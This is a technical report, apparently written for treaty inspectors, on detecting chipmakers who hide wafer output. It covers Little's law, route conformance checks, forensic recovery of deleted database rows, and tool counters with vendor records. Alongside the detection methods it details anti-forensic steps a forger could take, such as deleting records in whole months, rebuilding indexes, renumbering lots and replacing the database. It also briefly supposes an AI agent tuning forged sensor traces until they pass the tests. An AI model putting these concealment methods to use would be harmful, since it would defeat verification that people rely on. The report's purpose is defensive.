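|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production log, most chips | All | All, partly from archives | Most, but close to the usual minimum | Old archives or backups, if any | Published up to 5 years, then inference |
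| Production log, automotive and military chips | All | All | All | Most | Published |
| Raw trace data | Most, with the oldest about to go | Little | Almost none | Almost none | Published for 3 months, then inference |
| Trace summaries | All | Most | Some | Little | Inference |
| Raw test results | All | Some | Little, unless a contract requires them | Little, unless a contract requires them | Inference |
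| Logs inside tools | Part | Only copies made elsewhere | Only copies made elsewhere | Only copies made elsewhere | Inference |
| Tool counters | Current totals and past readings that someone recorded | The same, with more resets | Scattered readings | Few readings | Inference |
| Purchase and export records | All | All | Most | Some | Published up to 5 years, then inference |
| Suppliers' files | All | Most | Many | Those under contracts of 10 years or more | Published for some companies |
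| Utility data | Bills and some detailed readings | Bills | Probably bills | Perhaps bills | Published settings for detail, otherwise inference |

After five years, an inspector would probably have an archived production log to compare with invoices, bills and suppliers' files, but few of the detailed machine records that are hardest to fake.

The volume of data affects how believable a fab's claim to have lost its records is. A fab that makes 252,000 wafers a year processes about 10,000 lots, which produce about 20 million track-in and track-out entries. If each entry is a kilobyte, a year's log is 20 gigabytes, and ten years of logs would fit on a laptop. The fab might well remove old entries from the live MES to keep it fast, but the cost of storage is a poor reason for not archiving them.

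Test files can be so large that a factory has a good reason to delete them. A manager at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries told Semiconductor Engineering that test files for some customers had grown from hundreds of megabytes per wafer in 2012 to 15 or 16 gigabytes. At that size, 12,000 wafers would produce nearly 200,000 gigabytes of files. If the factory has deleted them, an inspector won't have the raw test results needed to expose false scrap.

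### What to secure first

Investigators of computer crime generally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. In a fab, this suggests the following order.

1. Stop the purges. Inspectors should copy the retention settings and the job history before anyone changes them, and then have the fab switch off the deletion jobs. Critical Manufacturing schedules its partitioning jobs for 1 a.m. each day, so inspectors who arrive in the morning have until that night. Companies already do something similar when they expect a lawsuit. Under TI Fluid Systems' *Record Management and Retention* (2018), the policy of a car-parts maker unrelated to Texas Instruments, a legal hold lasts until the legal department releases it in writing. The utility, tool vendors and packaging companies should receive the same request on the same day.

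2. Copy the logs inside the tools. A tool that keeps running may keep overwriting its history, so the busiest tools come first, along with any that every wafer must pass through.

3. Read the counters. Inspectors should photograph the values that appear only on the tools' screens, and the fab should replace no parts until they have done so. At ten minutes per tool, a fab with 1,500 tools would take 250 hours, or about three working days for a team of ten.

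4. Seal the backups. They can wait because they do not normally change from day to day, but someone should guard them from the start. A backup made before the forger acted may contain the original log, which makes it an obvious thing to destroy. In Critical Manufacturing's system, a fab can mark old months as read-only, back them up once and leave them out of later backups, so there may be only one copy to find.

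It would be more practical for inspectors to seal most of the raw trace data in place and copy only the data from selected tools and weeks than to keep a copy of everything. In 2021, GlobalFoundries was sending more than three terabytes of data a day to outside storage. At that rate, a 90-day freeze on deletion would add more than 270 terabytes to storage. Copying one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) over a connection of ten gigabits a second would take more than nine days.

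A freeze on deleting records may come too late if it starts on the day of the first inspection. If the negotiations took a year, factories would already have routinely deleted most of the raw trace data from before the talks. Governments could agree to stop deletions when the talks begin, before settling how many chips each side may have.

### Telling routine deletion from deliberate destruction

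The basic check is to compare the gaps with the deletion schedule that applied when the records disappeared. Suppose that inspectors arrive on 1 June 2027 at a fab that deletes each monthly block of its history database once all the lots in it have been finished for 1,800 days. The cutoff is then 27 June 2022. The June 2022 block should still exist, because some of its lots were finished after that date, and so should every later block. The schedule would therefore explain why the 2021 records are missing, but not why October 2024 is.

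The number of records missing from a month is also useful evidence. The fab in the running example makes about 840 lots a month, and the forger has deleted the records of 40. Routine deletion by monthly blocks would remove the records of all 840 or none. If gaps in the lot numbers, or a copy held elsewhere, show that only 40 are missing, routine deletion is a poor explanation.

Gaps that affect only some lots can be innocent if the fab's retention periods vary by product. A fab may keep records of automotive lots for 15 years and of phone chips for five, so a seven-year-old log could properly contain only the automotive lots. A log missing one customer's lots but not others of the same type and age would be harder to explain.

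A careful forger would delete whole months of records and describe the deletion as routine. For large databases, Critical Manufacturing recommends moving a block of records into a temporary table and then deleting the table, which avoids filling the database's log of changes. Someone who did this early for a chosen month might leave little trace in that log. The job history could show the deletion, but only for a few weeks. A missing change history doesn't prove much either, because old versions of records can be trimmed automatically. Microsoft's *Manage retention of historical data in system-versioned temporal tables* explains how to do this and uses six months as its example.

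The forger could also change the retention policy. A fab that cut its retention period from five years to one after negotiations began would lose four years of records while following its own rules. Inspectors should ask for earlier versions of the policy, the date of each change and who approved it. Large customers may have copies, since they often review a fab's quality procedures. Texas Instruments publishes a list of revisions to its guidelines going back to 2014.

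Deletion after a freeze is much more serious, because the ordinary schedule no longer applies. It could still be an accident, such as a deletion job that someone forgot to switch off, but the fab should be able to show which job ran and what it removed. An accident is hard to believe if the missing records cover the same months in which the tool counters and the production log disagree.

Many gaps will remain unexplained, and a government can always blame a failed disk or a careless contractor, much as Iraq told United Nations inspectors that documents had been lost. Inspectors should treat an unexplained gap as uncertainty about output, without assuming either that the fab made what it declared or that it hid as much as it could. An agreement could discourage such gaps by counting the affected months at the fab's full capacity unless other records support a lower figure. It would have to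 exempt records deleted under a schedule that predated the negotiations, so that an honest fab isn't penalized for following its own rules.

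## Check the production log against itself

Many entries in a production log depend on one another. If a lot leaves an etching tool in one building at 10:05 and enters a furnace in another at 10:06, at least one entry is wrong. An inspector can look for such contradictions, for signs that someone invented the data, and for traces of later editing in the database. All this evidence is inside the fab, so a forger with enough access could in principle make it consistent, but that would take a lot of work. The 480 deleted lots in the running example had nearly a million entries, each tied to a tool, a time and a set of wafers.

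### Could a real factory have produced this log?

The simplest test is to count wafers. If engineers split a lot of 25 into lots of 12 and 13 and one wafer breaks before they merge the lots, the merged lot should have 24. Each wafer's identity code must belong to exactly one lot at a time. A forger who reduces a lot from 25 wafers to 20 partway along the route has to account for the five missing codes and change the count at every later step.

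Many tools treat wafers in sealed chambers that hold one wafer at a time, so the log shouldn't show one of these chambers working on two lots at once. (Furnaces and cleaning baths take several lots together and need their own limits.) This makes it hard to invent a lot that went through the whole route, especially in a busy fab, which has few free slots. The forger has to find about a thousand of them, in the right order, on tools that can run the right recipes, with enough time between them to move the lot.

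Deleting lots is easier, but it leaves unexplained free slots. Suppose the fab's lithography tools were actually busy 90% of the time. If the forger deletes one lot in 21, the log shows the tools busy less than 86% of the time, even though other lots were waiting. Tools can legitimately stand idle while lots wait, for example because a mask is missing or a technician is absent, but this should be about as common in the suspect months as in other months. The forger could fill the gaps with false repairs, but that would add about 31 hours of downtime per tool every month.

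Each move between tools should also have a transport record. *Modeling and Wafer Defect Analysis in Semiconductor Automated Material Handling Systems* (Wagner, Schwenke and Kabitzsch, 2012) describes the transport log of a large fab that uses 200-millimetre wafers. For each trip, the log records the lot number, where and when the trip started and ended, and any change of destination on the way. It leaves out the exact path because recording every movement could have overloaded the computers that control the conveyors, but an inspector needs only the two ends of each trip. If the fab still had transport records from the year in question, a lot number that appeared in them but not in the production log would be strong evidence of deletion.

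### Little's law

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects three numbers that every fab tracks:

L = λW

Here L is the average work in progress (the wafers the fab has started but not finished), λ is the output rate, and W is the cycle time, the average time a wafer spends in the fab. In an invented example from a Micron training presentation, a fab that produces 7,000 wafers a week with a cycle time of 10 weeks has 70,000 wafers in progress.

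The law comes from counting wafer-days in two ways, by wafer and by day. Suppose N wafers pass through the fab in T days and spend a total of S wafer-days there. The average cycle time is S/N, the average work in progress is S/T and the output rate is N/T. Multiplying the output rate by the average cycle time gives S/T, the average work in progress.

The fab in the running example really made 21,000 wafers a month. With a cycle time of three months, it had 63,000 wafers in progress on an average day. After the deletions, the log shows only 20,000 a month, which would put 60,000 in progress. If the planners' old weekly reports still show 63,000, then the output must have been 63,000 / 3 = 21,000 a month, and the log is missing 12,000 wafers for the year.

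This test depends on the old reports, because deleting a lot completely removes its wafer-days from both sides of the equation. The altered log still obeys Little's law, with 60,000 wafers in progress and 20,000 finished each month. The test can detect the deletion if the forger overlooked a record of the original totals. The daily count of "moves", or wafer steps completed, is another such record. On a route of 1,000 steps, finishing 21,000 wafers a month requires about 700,000 moves a day, and finishing 20,000 requires about 667,000.

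The law must be accurate enough to reveal a 5% discrepancy. Its usual form assumes a steady state, and Rust, writing at the chipmaker AMD in *Using Little's Law to Estimate Cycle Time and Cost* (2008), says that a fab is arguably never in one because its bottlenecks and mix of products keep changing. This is a serious problem for forecasting, but less so for an inspector with records of a past period. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* points out that the relationship is numerically exact over a finite time. The remaining difficulty is that a fab is never empty, so some lots are only partly finished when the period begins or ends. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* shows how to estimate and remove the resulting bias, and recommends reporting a confidence interval with the answer.

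Mistakes in the cycle time matter more. An error of just over four days in a three-month cycle would produce a discrepancy as large as the forger's. INFICON, which sells software to fabs, warns that the average must include scrapped wafers. Its example is a railway that sends 70 cars a week from San Francisco. Half the cars leave the train at Kansas City after three weeks, and the rest reach New York after five. The average is four weeks, so 280 cars are in transit. Someone who used five weeks for every car would get 350, and might think 70 cars had gone missing.

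The secret lots may also have moved faster than the others. If they took only two months, they would have added only 2,000 wafers to the work in progress. The inspector, using the three-month average from the remaining lots, would then estimate about 670 missing wafers a month instead of 1,000.

### Comparing each lot with its permitted route

An inspector can also check whether each lot followed its route. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes methods for comparing an event log with a model of the permitted process. These methods list deviations and calculate a score called fitness, for each sequence and for the whole log. The simplest methods test separate rules, such as "clean the wafer before it enters the furnace". Others replay the logged steps through the model and count the points where the model doesn't allow the next step, or look for the best alignment between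 the logged sequence and one the model allows.

*Process Mining Meets Visual Analytics* (2022) calls alignment the state of the art. Alignment software pairs each logged step with a permitted one where it can. It adds a penalty for each logged step that the route does not allow at that point and for each required step missing from the log, then chooses the pairing with the lowest total penalty.

| Permitted route | Deposit | Print | (none) | Etch | Clean | Measure |
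|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged steps | Deposit | Print | Print | Etch | (none) | Measure |

This stretch has two mismatches, a second printing and a missing cleaning step. There would be ten if none of the five permitted steps matched any of the five logged ones, so a common scoring method gives it a fitness of 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. The missing cleaning step is more suspicious than the second printing, which is probably honest rework. If it is rework, the log should also contain an entry for stripping off the first pattern.

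Real processes can deviate a lot from the official procedure without dishonesty. In *Process Mining Applied to the Test Process of Wafer Steppers in ASML*, Rozinat, de Jong and colleagues studied logs of 154,966 events from tests that ASML, the leading maker of lithography tools, ran on 24 of its machines before shipping them. According to Business Process Incubator's *Applying Process Mining to the Test Process of ASML*, the official test sequence had a fitness of only 38%. One reason was that engineers ran extra tests after a failure. Of the 360 test codes in the logs, 176 did not belong to any official stage, and Rozinat and colleagues attribute most of these to diagnosis.

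A fab's production log should fit much better, because the MES normally blocks a wrong step. The inspector should still compare suspect lots with similar lots from the same fab rather than use a fixed pass mark. Aligning each suspect lot with the routes of both products would help detect relabelling. If a lot labelled as phone chips fits the AI processor's route better than the phone chip's, someone has probably changed the product code but not the logged steps. This check works only if the two routes differ in their steps or recipes, and a forger who copied the phone chip's steps into the log would pass it.

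### Signs of invented data

Someone who invents a wafer lot also has to invent its sensor readings. A sample purchase specification from PDF Solutions requires a tool to report at least 5,000 parameters ten times a second. At that rate, a two-minute step produces six million values. The easiest way to get them is to copy the readings from a real wafer.

Exact copies are easy to find. Suppose only 20 readings in a trace contain independent noise, and the last digit of each is equally likely to be any of the ten digits. The chance that two real traces would match in all 20 is one in 10<sup>20</sup>. A year's output of 252,000 wafers gives about 32 billion pairs, so even one accidental match would be very unlikely. The inspector should leave out sensors that hardly vary, such as one on a valve that stays shut.

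A forger could add random noise to each copy, but could easily add too little or the wrong kind. With 480 independent lots, an inspector can estimate the normal spread of a measurement to within about 3%, so invented values with 20% too little spread would be detectable. In practice, neighbouring lots share tool conditions and are not independent, which weakens the test. Readings from different sensors should also be consistent with one another. When a gas valve opens, for instance, the chamber pressure should respond after the usual delay.

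Digits and timestamps can also reveal forgery. People who make up numbers tend to overuse some digits and avoid using the same digit twice in a row. A random number generator doesn't produce these patterns, but it may produce values that the instrument can't. If a gauge measures pressure in steps of 0.25, a reading that ends in .37 did not come from it. The specification from PDF Solutions requires the intervals between trace reports to be accurate to within 1%, which is a millisecond either way when readings are a tenth of a second apart. Real intervals will vary slightly within that limit, so perfectly even spacing may indicate a careless forgery.

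Tool behaviour also changes over months, which is harder to imitate. Readings drift as parts wear, and two chambers of the same design rarely behave identically. In a case described by PDF Solutions, engineers investigating leaky transistors found that the reflected power in an etching tool (the radio power that bounces back from the chamber) had risen immediately after routine maintenance, both in the spike at the start of the step and in the steady level after it. Someone who copied an earlier trace and dated it after the maintenance would have put both at the wrong level. This test can still work years later, even if the fab has kept only the averages, because a shift in level changes the average.

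Investigators in other fields have detected fraud from much smaller datasets. In 2002, physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments by Jan Hendrik Schön, a researcher at Bell Labs, had identical noise. A committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined. Schön had deleted the raw data, which he blamed on a lack of disk space. In 2012, the anaesthetist John Carlisle analysed 168 clinical trials by Yoshitaka Fujii and found that 28 of 33 variables had distributions unlikely to occur by chance. A Japanese inquiry concluded that 172 of Fujii's 212 papers contained fabricated data.

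The closest parallel to a fab's records is a study of honesty that used car mileages from 13,488 insurance policies. In 2021, three researchers showed that the distances driven were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000 miles, with an abrupt cutoff there. Real drivers cluster around a typical distance, and a few drive much further. The later odometer readings also lacked the round numbers that people normally write when they report their own mileage.

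These cases show that the tests can work, but not how often they fail, because they include only forgers who were caught. Schön and Fujii also worked without modern AI. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 invent a clinical dataset comparing two eye operations. Statisticians who examined it found names that did not match the patients' sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relationship between measurements taken before and after surgery.

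A forger today would probably do better. A fab has millions of real traces, and the forger could use them to train a model that generates new ones for a given chamber, recipe and date. An AI agent could also run the tests described here on the forged traces and correct whatever failed. Inspectors could use AI to compare every sensor on every wafer, which no team of people could do by hand. It is hard to predict whether forgers or inspectors would gain more. A model trained on the fab's own data might reproduce the drift and the noise very well, and a detector trained on crude fakes might miss it. A few real traces that the forger had forgotten, such as extracts a tool vendor took to diagnose a fault, would be more useful to the inspector than such a detector.

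### Gaps, clocks and old backups

The forger in the running example deleted real records and invented none, so the inspector also has to look for changes to the database, and can start with missing serial numbers. If the fab numbers its lots consecutively, deleting the records of 480 of the year's 10,080 lots leaves 480 numbers missing. Cancelled orders also leave gaps, and many databases skip a number when an operation fails, so the inspector should compare the rate of missing numbers with that of other months.

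Row numbers can reveal records added late, because many databases number new rows in sequence. If a row dated March 2024 has a number among those of rows from February 2026, someone probably added it in 2026. A clock can be wrong for innocent reasons, such as a change to summer time or a failed battery, but such an error should affect every lot the computer recorded at the time.

An old backup is better evidence. If a backup from January 2025 contains 840 lots for October 2024 and the live database contains 800, comparing them shows the lot number, product, route and wafer count of each of the 40 missing lots. The comparison would also reveal relabelled lots. The fab should be able to explain each difference.

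Databases also keep logs of their own changes, but administrators can often alter these logs. *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches* (Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, 2017) reports that an administrator can edit Oracle's audit log with ordinary database commands, and that PostgreSQL and MySQL keep their audit logs as readable text files. The transaction log, which a database uses to recover from a crash, is harder to edit. But an administrator can switch to a new log file, change the data, switch files again and delete the file that recorded the change.

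### Daily codes from an outside notary

*Tamper Detection in Audit Logs* (Snodgrass, Yao and Collberg, 2004) describes a four-part system for catching an intruder who has complete control of the database and the computer it runs on.

1. The database never discards old data. If a user deletes or changes a row, the database keeps the old version and adds the time at which it stopped being current.

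2. For each transaction (a group of changes that the database makes together), the software computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It combines each hash with the one before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole chain.

3. About once a day, it sends the latest hash to an outside notary, which records the time and returns a receipt.

4. To check the log, a separate program recomputes the chain and asks the notary whether the results match.

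An intruder can change a row and recompute all the later hashes, but can't change what the notary received. In tests with a simulated bank of four million accounts, the system increased running time by 9% to 16%. Checking a log took less than 1% of the time needed to create it. During the tests, the system contacted the notary every five seconds, a much heavier load than once a day. The prototype used SHA-1, a hash function no longer considered secure, but a newer one could replace it.

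With daily receipts, the check shows that someone altered a particular day's records, but not which ones. Pavlou and Snodgrass's *Forensic Analysis of Database Tampering* presents four methods for working out when the tampering happened and which data it affected. Neither the check nor these methods work on records made before the fab installed the system, and few fabs are likely to have installed one. Wagner and colleagues add that the hashes are useless if an administrator has switched off logging. Inspectors could protect future records with published commitments, which rely on the same idea.

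### Finding deleted records in storage

Deleted data can remain on a disk even if nobody planned to keep it. A database divides its storage into pages, typically of four or eight kilobytes, each containing a header, a directory of where its rows are, and the rows themselves. When a user deletes a row, the database usually marks it as deleted and leaves the contents in place until it needs the space. The database also keeps indexes, which are sorted lists of values with pointers to the rows that contain them, and an index often keeps the old value after the row is gone.

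*Database forensic analysis through internal structure carving* (Wagner, Rasin and Grier, 2015) presents a tool that reads these pages without using the database software, a technique called page carving. The tool worked with eight database products. It learns the layout of a new one by loading made-up data into it and checking how the storage changes.

In the 2017 work, the researchers compared the recovered rows with the audit log. They deleted two rows from a MySQL table of 100,000 and removed that command from the log, then deleted ten more and left the second command in. The tool recovered all 12 rows. Eleven matched the logged command, including one of the two secretly deleted rows, which happened to fit its conditions. The twelfth matched no logged command, and one such row is enough to show that the log is incomplete. When the researchers overwrote that row, they could still recover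 part of it from the indexes.

A system administrator can bypass the database's logs by editing its files with another program. Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, in *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving* (2018), tested this on PostgreSQL by adding five records, changing a value in 41 and erasing 3,085. They compared the table with its indexes, which the edits had mostly left unchanged. This exposed all the added and erased records and 40 of the 41 changes. The remaining change had raised a value by one in both the table and the index, and detecting it required an additional index of hashed values.

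The method can check only columns that have an index. An MES probably has one for lot numbers and product codes, because engineers search for them often, but perhaps not for the number of wafers scrapped. Rebuilding an index can also destroy the evidence. After one rebuild of a small table, Oracle's storage still contained all the old index pages, MySQL's contained two, and PostgreSQL's contained none. Neither study tested Microsoft's SQL Server, although the 2015 tool could read its pages.

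The tool should be fast enough. It read database files at 1 to 1.5 megabytes a second, so a year's log of 20 gigabytes would take about five hours. It is less certain how long the remnants last. The fab adds about 55,000 entries a day, so if the database reused the space left by deleted entries, it could overwrite nearly a million of them in less than three weeks. In a history database with a separate block for each month, new entries would go into the current month's block, so entries deleted from an old month might last much longer.

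### Honest corrections

Fabs routinely change their records for good reasons. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Issues Mount In Chip Manufacturing* mentions wrong lot numbers, incomplete files and missing test results. An executive at Synopsys, which sells software for analysing chip data, says that large customers take about two months to sort out their data problems, and that about half a percent of the data still needs manual review after that. That figure covers data from many factories and suppliers, and the share may be lower for an MES. But if the same share of the fab's 20 million annual entries needed correcting, there would be 100,000 corrections a year, most of them routine.

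The inspector therefore needs to look at how the changes are spread across dates, lots and user accounts. Staff usually find mistakes within days, often because the next tool rejects the lot or a customer complains. Their corrections involve many products and many user accounts, and include a reason. A forger preparing for an inspection would be more likely to change hundreds of old lots in a few nights, from one or two accounts.

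The direction of the changes can also suggest falsification. If honest corrections were equally likely to raise or lower the recorded number of AI wafers, the chance that 20 in a row would all lower it would be about one in a million. Real corrections may lower it more often than they raise it, since a fab is probably more likely to discover a broken wafer late than to find an extra good one. The inspector can estimate how often honest corrections lower the count from the records of products that nobody had a reason to hide.

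Large groups of changes can also be legitimate. When a fab moves to new MES software, millions of records may get a new modification date in one weekend. After a merger, a fab may rename every product. Those changes should cover the whole database and appear in project plans, invoices and emails from the time. It would be suspicious if a software move had changed the dates for every product but the wafer counts only for AI processors.

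### What an administrator could remove

An administrator with full access to the database, the computer and the backups could remove most of the evidence inside the MES.

| Evidence | How to remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in lot numbers | Renumber the other lots | Old numbers in transport logs, test files and customers' reports |
| Audit and transaction logs | Switch them off, edit them or delete them | A gap in the logs, or copies on another computer |
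| Deleted rows in storage | Overwrite them | Old values in the indexes |
| Old index values | Rebuild the indexes | Old index pages, in some databases |
| Earlier versions in backups | Destroy or replace the backups | Copies held elsewhere, or a list of backups that no longer exist |

The most thorough way to falsify the log would be to load the false records into a new database and destroy the old disks. There would be no deleted rows to recover, and the row numbers could run in perfect order. The fab could say that it had replaced an old server, which fabs do every few years. Snodgrass and his co-authors recognised that an intruder could rerun every transaction with any changes they wanted, and relied on the notary's dated receipts to expose it. Without those receipts, an inspector might find nothing wrong with the new database.

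The false log would still have unexplained gaps in the tools' schedules. The forger could remove them by simulating a fab that made 240,000 wafers and using the simulated times for every lot. But those times would conflict with any real times left in the trace data, the test files and the progress reports customers had already received.

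## Compare the log with tool counters and vendor service records

Most tools count their own work, so a forger who replaces the whole MES database still has to account for those counts. Technicians use them to decide when to clean a chamber or replace a part. In the running example, deleting 480 lots from the production log did not change the tools' counters.

### What tools count

Sun's *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)* describes a 2021 update to SEMI E10, the industry's standard for measuring how reliably tools run. The standard already included measures of reliability based on time and number of cycles. The update added measures based on other kinds of work, such as the hours a generator supplies radio-frequency power and the number of pulses a lithography tool's laser fires. This gives fabs and vendors common definitions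 for some counters, although the standard is meant to help them discuss breakdowns, not to prove how much a fab made.

The table shows typical arrangements, which vary between tools.

| Counter | What makes it rise | Where the count usually is | Who can usually reset it | Value as a check on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Each wafer the tool finishes | Tool's control computer | Fab engineers, vendor technicians | High |
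| Exposures | Each rectangle of pattern a lithography tool prints | Tool's control computer | Vendor technicians | High, if the number per wafer is known |
| Laser pulses | Each flash of the light source | Light source's own controller | Vendor technicians | Fairly high, but pulses per wafer vary by layer |
| Plasma hours | Time with the plasma switched on | Tool's computer or power generator | Fab engineers | Medium, because chamber cleaning also adds hours |
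| Pump hours | Time the vacuum pump runs | Pump's controller | Whoever services the pump | Low |
| Robot cycles | Each movement of a wafer inside the tool | Robot's controller | Vendor technicians | Medium, because tests add movements |

Pump hours are a poor guide to wafer output because pumps normally keep running while a tool waits for work. Edwards' *Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time* describes a fab that scheduled pump maintenance by age and running time. That makes sense for maintenance, but a pump that runs all year records 8,760 hours whether the fab makes 240,000 wafers or 252,000.

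Many tools keep a lifetime total as well as separate counts for parts that wear out. The lifetime total is more useful to an inspector because replacing a part should not reset it. If a count is stored in the part's own electronics, it leaves the fab with the old part, and a refurbished replacement may arrive with a count from another fab.

A password usually protects the reset function but may not identify who used it. SEMI warns that outsiders can take over vendors' accounts and that the remote access software may be insecure. A forger could therefore reset a counter under a vendor technician's name. The vendor's service records would then contain no visit or remote session matching the reset.

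### The lithography-pass calculation

The inspector should start with tools that every wafer must visit. Lithography tools are a good choice because every patterned layer needs one and a fab has relatively few of them. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives a speed of 230 wafers an hour for one of its latest models, so one tool running continuously could handle about two million wafers a year. If the fab in the example has ten, the inspector has to add up the counters on all ten, because the MES may send a lot to any of several tools.

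A pass is one trip of one wafer through a lithography tool. The example assumes 60 passes per wafer. Cymer's *Form 10-K* for 2009 gave 30 to 50 patterned layers for the chips of that time, and some layers of newer chips need more than one pass. The real figure should be calculated separately for each product from the declared routes. It can change when a fab buys new tools. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) explains that ASML's newest extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, called High-NA, can print in one exposure some layers that would otherwise need several.

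The inspector then adds an allowance for rework (reprinted patterns) and for test wafers. With an allowance of 2%, the calculation is:

Expected passes = 240,000 × 60 × 1.02 = 14.69 million

The counters show 15.42 million passes, 5% more than expected from the log. Dividing the difference of about 734,000 passes by 61.2 passes per wafer (60 plus 2%) gives 12,000 wafers, the number the forger deleted.

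The fab could reply that it did more rework and testing than the inspector allowed for. To explain the whole gap, the allowance would have to be 15.42 / 14.4 − 1, or about 7.1%. That is possible, especially for a new process, but it would mean about 2,000 extra passes a day. At 230 wafers an hour, those passes would take more than 50 minutes a day on each of the ten tools, and the engineers would probably have complained in writing about the lost time.

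Etching tool counters can help test this explanation. If engineers find a bad pattern, they normally strip it off before etching the wafer. Heavy rework therefore raises the lithography counters but not the etching counters, while hidden wafers raise both. Extra test wafers are harder to rule out because a fab can run them through any tool.

If the true allowance is between 1% and 3%, the counters imply an output of between 249,600 and 254,500 wafers, which is still well above the declared 240,000. The number of hidden wafers also depends on how many passes each one needed. If the secret chips needed 80 passes per wafer instead of 60, the same gap would represent only 9,000 wafers.

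Unfinished wafers can cause another error. If the fab had 6,000 more wafers in progress at the end of the year than at the start, and they were halfway through on average, they would account for 180,000 passes, more than 1% of the total, without adding to the year's output. The inspector can avoid this error by adding up the lithography steps logged between the two counter readings, instead of multiplying finished wafers by 60. This total also includes any rework that the fab logged properly, so the allowance has to cover only what the log leaves out.

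### Joining the readings

A counter that someone has reset during the year needs more work. The table shows invented readings for one of the ten tools.

| Date | Event | Reading before | Reading after | Passes since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Routine service | 412,000 | 412,000 | |
| 14 April | Part replaced | 847,000 | 0 | 435,000 |
| 20 September | Control computer replaced | 672,000 | 0 | 672,000 |
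| 31 December | Routine service | 435,000 | 435,000 | 435,000 |

The correct count is 1,542,000 passes, a tenth of the fab's total. Subtracting the first reading from the last would give only 23,000. The tool averaged about 4,200 passes a day in all three periods, which suggests that no reset is missing from the table. A secret reset in June would have sharply lowered the average for the middle period.

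Sometimes nobody recorded the reading before a reset. Suppose the April reading is missing, and the last one before it was 661,000 on 1 March. At its usual rate, the tool would have made about 186,000 passes in the 44 days before the reset. The true number must be between zero and 243,000, the most it could make at 230 wafers an hour. For one tool, the largest possible error is about 1% of the fab's annual total. If all ten tools had the same gap, the true total could be between 13.6 million and 16 million. The declared figure would then be possible, but only if the tools had run about 40% below their usual rate for those six weeks. The production log should show whether they did.

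A counter reading taken today is a weak check on one past year. After five years at the rate in the example, the ten tools would have counted about 77 million passes, and the hidden passes would make up less than 1% of that total. An error of one percentage point in the allowance would be enough to conceal them. The inspector needs readings from near the start and end of the suspect year, and the vendor's files may be the best place to find them.

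### Service reports, parts and remote monitoring

A technician who services a tool usually records its counter readings in a report, which goes back to the vendor with a date and the tool's serial number. A forger who later lowers the counter or edits the fab's copy of the report can't change the vendor's copy without help. Two such reports a year apart are enough for the calculation if the counter wasn't reset between them.

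The light sources in lithography tools are a good example because some fabs pay for them by use. Most layers need deep-ultraviolet light from a laser that fires up to 6,000 pulses a second. Cymer, an American company that ASML now owns, makes many of these lasers. Cymer's 2009 report describes a service contract called OnPulse, under which a customer's costs "scale directly with pulse utilization" and Cymer monitors the laser continuously. The invoices should therefore depend on how many pulses the fab used. Both companies also had a reason to check the count at the time, since a wrong count would cost one of them money.

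These contracts were already common in the 2000s. Laser Focus World's *Cymer's OnPulse LaserLife program covers 900 installed lithography light sources* (2008) reports that the contracts covered more than 900 of Cymer's 3,300 installed lasers. By 2015, Cymer also had a system that could record laser data in real time for each rectangle of pattern on the wafer (Photonics Online, 2015). Cacouris writes that most chipmakers use data from this system or similar ones. If the old data survive, they could show when a fab was printing as well as how much.

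ASML must also be collecting some wafer counts from its customers' tools, because it reported that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines by the end of 2025. TrendForce quotes an ASML executive as saying the total was more than 1.35 million by September 2026. An inspector would need the figures for individual tools, and would need to ask whether a wafer that went through a machine ten times counted as one or ten.

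Counting service visits is much less precise than reading the counters. In Cymer (2017), a manager at Toshiba's memory business describes testing an interval of 40 billion pulses between services. If each pass uses 50,000 pulses, one interval covers 800,000 passes, so the 734,000 hidden passes would add less than one service visit across the whole fab in a year.

Upgrades can mislead an inspector even more. The package that Cymer announced in 2017 made service intervals 33% longer, so an inspector who assumed the old interval would underestimate the number of pulses by a quarter. Silicon Semiconductor reports that an earlier upgrade increased the interval between gas refills from 100 million pulses to 2 billion. An inspector who counted refills without knowing this would estimate a twentieth of the true use.

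Parts orders have similar problems. Cymer estimated in 2009 that a laser in a production fab would need up to four new discharge chambers (where the light is made) a year, depending on use. Ten lasers would need at most 40, so 5% more production would add about two, and a fab might easily buy two extra for its storeroom. Technicians may also replace parts early to avoid a breakdown. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* says that most maintenance schedules are based on qualitative experience and produce inconsistent results across machines.

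Parts returned to the vendor may provide better evidence. Cymer charged less for a new part if the customer returned the worn one, and it based some warranties on use. Settling such a warranty claim requires finding out how much the part was used before it failed. An inspector could use that figure as another dated reading, provided the vendor had recorded which tool the part came from.

### When vendor records are missing or unreliable

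A fab that maintains its own tools may have no outside record of their counters. The readings then go into the fab's maintenance database, which a forger with enough authority could change. However, the database is small enough that inspectors could copy all of it on their first day. Semiconductor Digest gives a figure of one to two gigabytes a year per 100 tools, so a fab with 1,500 tools would produce 15 to 30 gigabytes a year.

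Vendor records also miss parts bought from unauthorised suppliers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes these suppliers as rampant in the chip industry and suggests that a Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, could replace the lasers in ASML's tools. If a fab stopped buying from Cymer halfway through the year, Cymer's records would show a fall in use even if production had not changed.

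Export controls may create the largest gap in vendor service records for an inspector of Chinese fabs. American toolmakers already can't service advanced Chinese fabs, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron still can, and keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching restrictions before the United States tried to impose them itself. The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

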